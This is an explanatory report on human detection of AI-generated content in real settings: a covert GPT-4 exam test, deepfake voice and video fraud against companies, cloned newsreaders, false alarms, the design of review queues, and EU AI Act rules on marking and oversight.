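Outside the laboratory, people come across synthetic content while marking exams, paying invoices or watching the news, usually without being told to look for it. Evidence about these situations comes from covert tests, in which researchers slip AI-made work into a real process, and from reports of individual frauds and hoaxes. Only covert tests give a detection rate, because the researchers know how many fakes they planted. Case reports cover situations that are hard to reproduce in an experiment, such as those involving live calls or large sums of money.

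### Exam answers at a British university

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a covert test at the University of Reading in summer 2023. The researchers used accounts for 33 invented students to submit 63 sets of GPT-4 answers, with the wording unchanged, to five take-home psychology exams. Real students submitted 1,134 sets. Some exams asked for four answers of up to 200 words and others for a 1,500-word essay.

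The markers, who did not know about the test, flagged 4 of the 63 submissions (6%) for poor practice or misconduct. Only two of the flags mentioned AI. With so few submissions, the true rate could be from about 2% to 15%. On average, the AI answers scored about half a grade boundary higher than the students' answers. The exception was a final-year exam, in which three AI essays scored towards the lower end.

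The markers knew about the threat. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and the department had told them to watch for answers that seemed too good, covered untaught material or cited references that did not support the claims. Markers who suspected AI use gave similar reasons, such as obscure or apparently non-existent references. Some had put the exam question into ChatGPT to compare its answer with the student's.

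When asked directly, the university lecturers in Ramos's review could tell AI-written academic excerpts from human ones with a d′ of about 0.5. The Reading markers may have been just as able to do this but much less willing to flag an answer. A judge with that d′ who flags 6% of AI answers would flag about 2% of genuine ones, or just over 20 of the 1,134 genuine answers. A strict criterion makes sense when a flag can lead to a misconduct case. Nobody can measure the markers' actual false alarm rate, because some of the real students may also have used AI.

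Markers flagged four sets of short answers and none of the 17 essays. This is only weak evidence that essays are harder to detect, because markers who flagged essays at the same rate as short answers would still have missed all 17 about one time in five.

Scarfe and colleagues think the 6% detection rate overstates how often markers would catch real cheating, since students can edit what a model writes. But markers in 2023 had only a few months' experience of ChatGPT's style, and the exam software had no AI classifier. A repeat with current models, experienced markers and a current classifier could give a very different rate.

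### Fraud by message, call and video

The best-documented company frauds follow a similar pattern. An employee receives a written message, apparently from a senior executive, about a confidential deal. The employee then gets a call in a synthetic voice, sometimes with a synthetic face.

| Case | First contact | Call | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, January 2024 | Email from a false finance chief | Pre-recorded group video | HK$200 million (about $26 million) |
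| Trading company, Hong Kong, May 2024 | WhatsApp message from a false finance chief | Video call of nearly 30 minutes | Nearly HK$4 million |
| Ferrari, Italy, July 2024 | WhatsApp messages from a false chief executive | Live call in a cloned voice | None |
| Fideuram, Italy, February 2026 | WhatsApp message from a false chief executive of the parent bank | Cloned voice of a lawyer | €95 million sent, €36 million still missing |
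| US indictment, November 2026 | Emails from false chief executives | Synthetic voice, sometimes with video, then a false lawyer | About $129 million alleged |

#### Arup and a second Hong Kong company

An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, had doubts at first but put them aside and made 15 transfers (Prakash, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, 2024). Police said that everyone else on the employee's video call was fake and that the fraudsters had used footage from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024).

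The fraudsters' recording could not answer questions, so they avoided being asked any. They gave their instructions, ended the meeting under a pretext and continued by instant message, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, a police superintendent says that such callers usually claim to be too busy to stay, so victims skip their questions. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with the head office in Britain.

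In the second Hong Kong case, police believe the fraudsters also played altered public footage. The call lasted nearly half an hour, far longer than the clips in most detection experiments, so a lack of viewing time probably does not explain why the fraud worked. The employee was taking instructions from a supposed boss and was not checking whether the face was real.

#### Ferrari

*Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes a failed fraud. A Ferrari executive received messages from an unfamiliar number with a photograph of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned an acquisition and asked for discretion. In the call that followed, the voice convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential, and that he needed a currency transaction carried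 out.

The request made the executive suspicious, and he then noticed the caller's slightly mechanical intonation. He asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

#### Fideuram

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. According to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026), Fideuram's chairman received a message in the name of Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent transfers to save a deal abroad. Avico (2026) reports in *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* that the message also gave practical reasons why Intesa could not make the payments itself.

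The cloned voice imitated a well-known business lawyer, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). The chairman believed the request and told his finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). Because the chairman's instruction was genuine, even finance staff who were excellent at recognising cloned voices would have found nothing wrong with it.

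#### The American indictment

In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three people in a scheme that allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), the three are awaiting extradition from Spain and Britain. No court has tested the allegations.

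According to the Associated Press article *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group used AI to copy the voices and sometimes the faces of chief executives. But prosecutors say one of the defendants usually played the British lawyers himself, working from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". If he used his own voice, a synthetic speech classifier that correctly labeled those calls as human would not have prevented the employee from losing the money.

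### Cloned newsreaders

Hoaxes aimed at the public can be even simpler, because the fake voice doesn't have to respond to listeners. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* describes two. In 2023, someone cloned the voices of newsreaders on the German programme *Tagesschau* to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine and the Covid-19 pandemic. In early 2025, far-right social media channels used a clone of the journalist Georgina Findlay's voice.

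Newsreaders are convenient targets for voice cloning because hours of their clean speech are publicly available, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs suggests a minimum of 30 minutes of audio. If a hoaxer plays the cloned voice over general footage, viewers cannot check whether the speaker's lips match the sound. In laboratory tests, listeners judged such voices correctly only about two thirds of the time.

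A newsreader and their broadcaster can tell immediately whether a clip of the newsreader is synthetic, because they know what they recorded. Most of the audience can't check this and may never see a correction.

### What gave the fakes away

None of these cases clearly shows someone catching a fake by eye or ear alone. At Ferrari, the person called noticed the strange request before the odd intonation, and confirmed the call was fake by asking a question that depended on shared knowledge. The account comes from unnamed people who already knew the call was fake, so hindsight may have made the voice seem more suspicious than it did at the time. At Arup, a check with head office exposed the fraud. At Reading, the suspicious signs that markers described were mostly in the answers' content and citations.

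The personal question worked because a voice clone copies a person's voice but not their memories. It would probably have worked at Arup too, since a recording cannot answer questions.

In every company fraud in the table, a written message prepared the victim for the call. It gave a reason for secrecy and often for urgency, so victims already had an explanation for anything unusual when they heard the voice. Participants in the laboratory experiments, by contrast, judge clips without a plausible story beforehand or a boss waiting for an answer.

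### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A victim who has already paid did not see or hear that the content was fake, so only a check, missing money or an investigation can then reveal the fraud. The way successful frauds come to light therefore does not show how often other people notice a fake voice and hang up.

People who recognize an attempted fraud rarely report it, because they have lost nothing. The attempt at Ferrari became news because the company is famous and insiders talked to a reporter. Ferrari declined to comment. Even large losses can take months to become public. The press reported the Arup fraud in February 2024 without the company's name, which became public in May. The Fideuram transfers took place in February 2026, and newspapers described them in September.

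The American indictment shows why it is hard to calculate a detection rate from such cases. If 20 of 2,000 targeted companies had paid, the fraudsters would have succeeded 1% of the time, but this would not mean that people detected 99% of the deepfakes. Most employees might have ignored the first email and never heard a synthetic voice. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many people took a call, and probably only the fraudsters know that.

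Official counts have the same weakness. Hong Kong police began keeping separate figures on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. The legislator who asked for the figures cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter of that year. The police had also logged 21 deepfake clips of officials and celebrities, 19 of them reported by the public. The list would probably omit any clip that convinced everyone who saw it.

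Bengio and colleagues likewise consider the harms from scams and other criminal uses of AI-generated content well documented, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

### Genuine content dismissed as fake

False alarms are even less likely to be counted, because a student who wrote every word of an essay often has no way to prove it. Scarfe and colleagues report that Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, first claimed a false alarm rate below 1% for its AI classifier. After the release, the company said that real-world results differed from those in its laboratory, with more false alarms on documents in which the tool found less than 20% AI writing.

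A false alarm rate of 1% would still be a serious problem at a university. If all 1,134 real submissions at Reading were the students' own work, a classifier with that rate would wrongly flag about 11 of them. The mistakes may also affect non-native English writers more often. GPTZero's developers advised against using its results to punish students.

People also reject authentic recordings, as most Democrats did with the live-microphone clip of Barack Obama in the study by Barari and colleagues. Such doubt matters more in wartime. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) describes the aftermath of a missile strike in February 2026 that killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school. President Trump suggested that the missile might have been somebody else's, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was American. In such a dispute, the liar's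 dividend could help whoever the footage incriminates.

In the same report, Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. If he is right, viewers have good reason to be suspicious, but they may also reject genuine footage. Undistracted participants in the study by Josephs and colleagues rejected more than a quarter of the real clips.

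## Designing human review from this evidence

False alarms are a particular problem for organisations that pay people to review content, because most of what reviewers see is genuine. Suppose 1% of the items in a queue of 10,000 are fake, and the reviewer matches the undistracted viewers Josephs and colleagues tested, who had a hit rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of 28%. The reviewer catches 73 of the 100 fakes but also flags 2,772 of the 9,900 real items, so only about 2.6% of the flags are correct.

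A manager might ask a second reviewer to check the flags. If that person is equally accurate and makes independent errors, they will flag 73% of the 73 fakes and 28% of the 2,772 real items again. That leaves 53 fakes among about 829 flags, or 6.4%. The second check also discards 20 fakes that the first reviewer caught, so the number of missed fakes rises from 27 to 47.

Real reviewers' errors are not independent, because they look at the same items. A genuine clip with odd lighting can look fake to everyone, and a very good fake has few flaws for anyone to notice. The bell-curve model reproduces the 84% accuracy of majority verdicts in Josephs and colleagues' study if about 30% of the variation in how fake the clips look is common to all viewers. The table assumes the same share for the queue.

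| Second reviewer's errors | Fakes still flagged | Real items still flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second reviewer | 73 | 2,772 | 2.6% |
| Independent of the first reviewer's | 53 | 776 | 6.4% |
| Partly shared (30%) | 57 | 1,133 | 4.8% |
| Identical to the first reviewer's | 73 | 2,772 | 2.6% |

For half the flags to be right at this prevalence, the hit rate has to be 99 times the false alarm rate. A reviewer who catches 73% of fakes could wrongly flag no more than about 0.7% of real items and still meet that ratio. Very few people in detection experiments come close to that. One exception is the panel of five readers experienced with AI text, whose majority vote wrongly flagged none of 150 human-written articles.

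### What reviewers see and for how long

The experiments on presidential speeches support giving reviewers the sound and picture instead of a transcript. Better generators may shrink the advantage of sound and picture, and the participants were not professional reviewers.

Direct evidence also supports giving reviewers more time, at least for still images. But a minimum viewing time may not help much when fakes are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

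There is no direct evidence yet that regular breaks help, because none of the studies of long sessions compared people who took breaks with people who did not.

The evidence for removing competing tasks is direct but limited. At the rates Josephs and colleagues measured, reviewers who were also counting digits would catch 67 fakes in the 10,000-item queue instead of 73, and would raise about 300 more false alarms. A lighter digit task made no clear difference to people judging cloned voices. Neither task closely resembles the message alerts and quotas that moderators deal with.

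### Rare fakes and the remedies from screening

The 73% and 28% come from a test in which half the clips were fake, and viewers were less willing to call a clip fake when fakes were rarer. If they kept adjusting in the same proportion down to 1% prevalence, which is untested, a reviewer would catch only about 16 of the 100 fakes and flag about 145 real items. People who search X-ray images also miss more targets when targets are rare.

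People miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory search task described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity is not the only cause of these misses. Targets make up well below 1% of cases in both jobs, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

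Much of the effect comes from a stricter criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. When fakes are rare, reviewers may therefore take in less evidence and also require more of it before flagging one.

#### Inserting known fakes

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons and bombs to X-ray images of ordinary bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners then see targets more often and find out whether they caught them, and that the airport can measure their performance.

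An organisation could do the same by adding known fakes to its queue. Raising the prevalence in the 10,000-item queue from 1% to 20% would take 2,375 of them, or about 24% more items to review. If reviewers behaved like the viewers who saw 20% fakes, they would catch about 55 of the 100 original fakes instead of 16, but they would also flag nearly 1,600 real items instead of about 145. Their ability to tell fakes from real items would be the same, so the gain would come from flagging items more readily.

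This remedy is borrowed from screening, where results are mixed. Only one of the seven remedies covered in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* raised detection of rare targets. It gave people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also raised false alarms. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as difficult to mitigate.

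Known fakes are still useful for measurement, since an organisation otherwise cannot count the fakes its reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 146 of 200 inserted fakes, the hit rate is probably between 67% and 79%. The inserted fakes need to come from current generators, or the test will be easier than the reviewers' actual job.

### Several independent judges

In the study by Postiglione and colleagues, averaging about six people's ratings raised accuracy by about 15 points. The groups' overall accuracy on benchmark videos was 89%. If a group were that accurate on both fake and real items, it would catch 89 fakes in the queue and flag 1,089 real items, so 7.6% of its flags would be right. This would take 60,000 judgments instead of 10,000, so group review is more practical for small numbers of important items.

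Groups were also much less likely to be confidently wrong, partly because averaging moderates extreme ratings. They made confident errors on 1.9% of benchmark videos and 1.0% of home videos, compared with 19% and 17% for individuals. Most demographic characteristics did not reliably predict who did the task well, so an organisation would do better to choose reviewers by testing them.

Research on screening gives mixed support for using pairs of reviewers. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which two readers missed significantly fewer targets than one. But in the experiments on the seven remedies, two people working together did no better than one. The pairs may have differed in how they combined their judgments.

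*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also reports fewer misses when different people search for different kinds of target. A review team could do this by having one person judge voices and another judge faces, which would fit the finding that these are separate abilities. Someone would still have to watch the clip with sound to check whether the voice matches the lips.

### When to show the machine's verdict

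A common recommendation is that reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the classifier's. No deepfake experiment has directly compared this order with the reverse. Josephs and colleagues, for example, had everyone judge each video first.

Reviewers should judge first because seeing the machine's answer early may shape what they notice. Judging first also gives the organisation a record of their unaided accuracy, which it needs to find out whether the classifier helps. However, people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, as the more confident participants in that study were.

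The tie-break simulations by Berger and colleagues suggest that the order may matter less than whether the verdicts stay independent. The simulations are good evidence for collecting the two verdicts separately, but nobody has tried the procedure with a working review team.

### Sending items to people or classifiers by channel

Of the three media, text is the best candidate for a classifier. At its false alarm rate in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram would wrongly flag only about two of 9,900 human texts, far fewer than most readers would. However, it would miss most of the text that some models write.

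People are a better choice than classifiers for reviewing home videos like those Postiglione and colleagues collected. The choice is harder for speech, because classifiers' results vary so much between collections.

Each of these comparisons is direct evidence about only one kind of material, so a general rule for text, audio or video is an inference. Whether a classifier was trained on similar generators and recording conditions seems to matter more than which of the three it is checking. Organisations would therefore do better to test each tool on a few hundred labelled items from their own queue, and to repeat the test when new generators appear.

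### Checks that do not rely on how the item looks or sounds

A second reviewer makes many of the same errors as the first, but a different kind of check may not. For example, when an airport screener flags a bag, staff typically test it for traces of explosives and search it by hand, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*.

For a suspicious message or call, the equivalent check is to contact the supposed sender through a number or address already on file. Suppose this check confirmed 90% of the fakes as fake and wrongly marked 1% of the real items as fake. Applied to the first reviewer's 2,845 flags, it would leave 66 fakes and 28 real items, so about 70% of the remaining flags would be correct. These rates are invented, and no experiment has measured how often such checks work. The evidence for them comes from cases such as Arup, where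 a call to head office exposed the fraud.

The check has to reach the person whose authority the request depends on. At Fideuram, the chairman would have had to call the parent bank's chief executive himself. A call from finance staff to the chairman would not have helped.

#### Origin records

An origin record is information about how a file was made, such as a hidden mark that an AI system adds to its output. European law now requires developers to add machine-readable marks. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models.

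A watermark is good evidence that AI was involved, but a missing one is weak evidence that an item is genuine, since fraudsters can choose tools that do not add marks. A mark also does not show intent to deceive, because many honest videos include synthetic narration. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, argues that most people who see marked content have no access to the software that reads the marks. Review teams would need that access to benefit from the marks. The benefit for review is still unproven, as there are no published hit rates for queues that mix marked and unmarked fakes.

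### From spotting AI content to checking AI work

A moderator judges whether a clip is genuine, while someone reviewing a chatbot's medical summary or an AI-drafted contract checks whether it contains errors or could cause harm. Some lessons from detection research apply to this second task better than others. In the closest recent experiments, people see an AI's verdict and then answer a question whose correct answer is known, which is simpler than finding the mistakes in a long document.

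**Prevalence** should carry over, because the arithmetic is the same for any rare target. It also means better AI systems may reduce the errors that get past reviewers by less than expected. Suppose the share of faulty outputs falls from 10% to 1%, so 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors instead of 1,000. At the miss rates from the laboratory search task, reviewers would miss 30 errors instead of 160, a drop to about a fifth even though total errors fell to a tenth. Those rates come from searching images, and reading may be different.

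**Mental load** probably carries over too, since checking a claim takes more reasoning than noticing an odd voice. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy at judging truth, but not authorship, fell over a session. This is only weak support because few participants reached the later items.

**Reliance on advice** may be stronger when people review an AI's finished work. In Berger and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people who had first disagreed with an AI accepted its verdict about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Reviewers often have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, so they may accept more errors than that. The 2025 face-matching experiment also suggests that people rely more on a machine under time pressure. Reviewers could work out their own answers for a sample of items before seeing the AI's, but for those items this takes nearly as much work as doing the task without AI.

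Clues to AI authorship, such as overused words, do not carry over to this job. Knowledge of the subject may therefore be more useful here than experience of reading AI text, although experience was more useful for recognising AI authorship.

The ranking of channels does not carry over to fact-checking either, because it depends on traces of how the clip was made. A person checking the facts in an AI-generated training video may do better with a transcript, which is easier to search and compare with sources. Extra reviewers will also help less if they all lack the same knowledge.

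Origin records cannot show whether an answer is correct. A better check for a written answer is to open the sources it cites, which is the equivalent of using a second contact route. Exam markers at Reading became suspicious partly because some references appeared not to exist.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on marking synthetic content and on human oversight, and only the marking rules apply so far. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. This duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*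 that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. According to the European Commission, the duty falls on the organisation and not on employees who follow its instructions.

The oversight rules cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, under the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily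 on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Detection experiments give this some support, because rare fakes and time pressure change people's judgments whether or not they know about the bias.

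The rule closest to the research on independent judges covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An exception applies to policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

Human review can also exempt text from labelling. Under Article 50, publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The article does not specify how thorough the review must be, although the guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July have a section on the exception. If a publisher relies on the exception and omits the label, any errors the reviewer misses reach readers without a warning.
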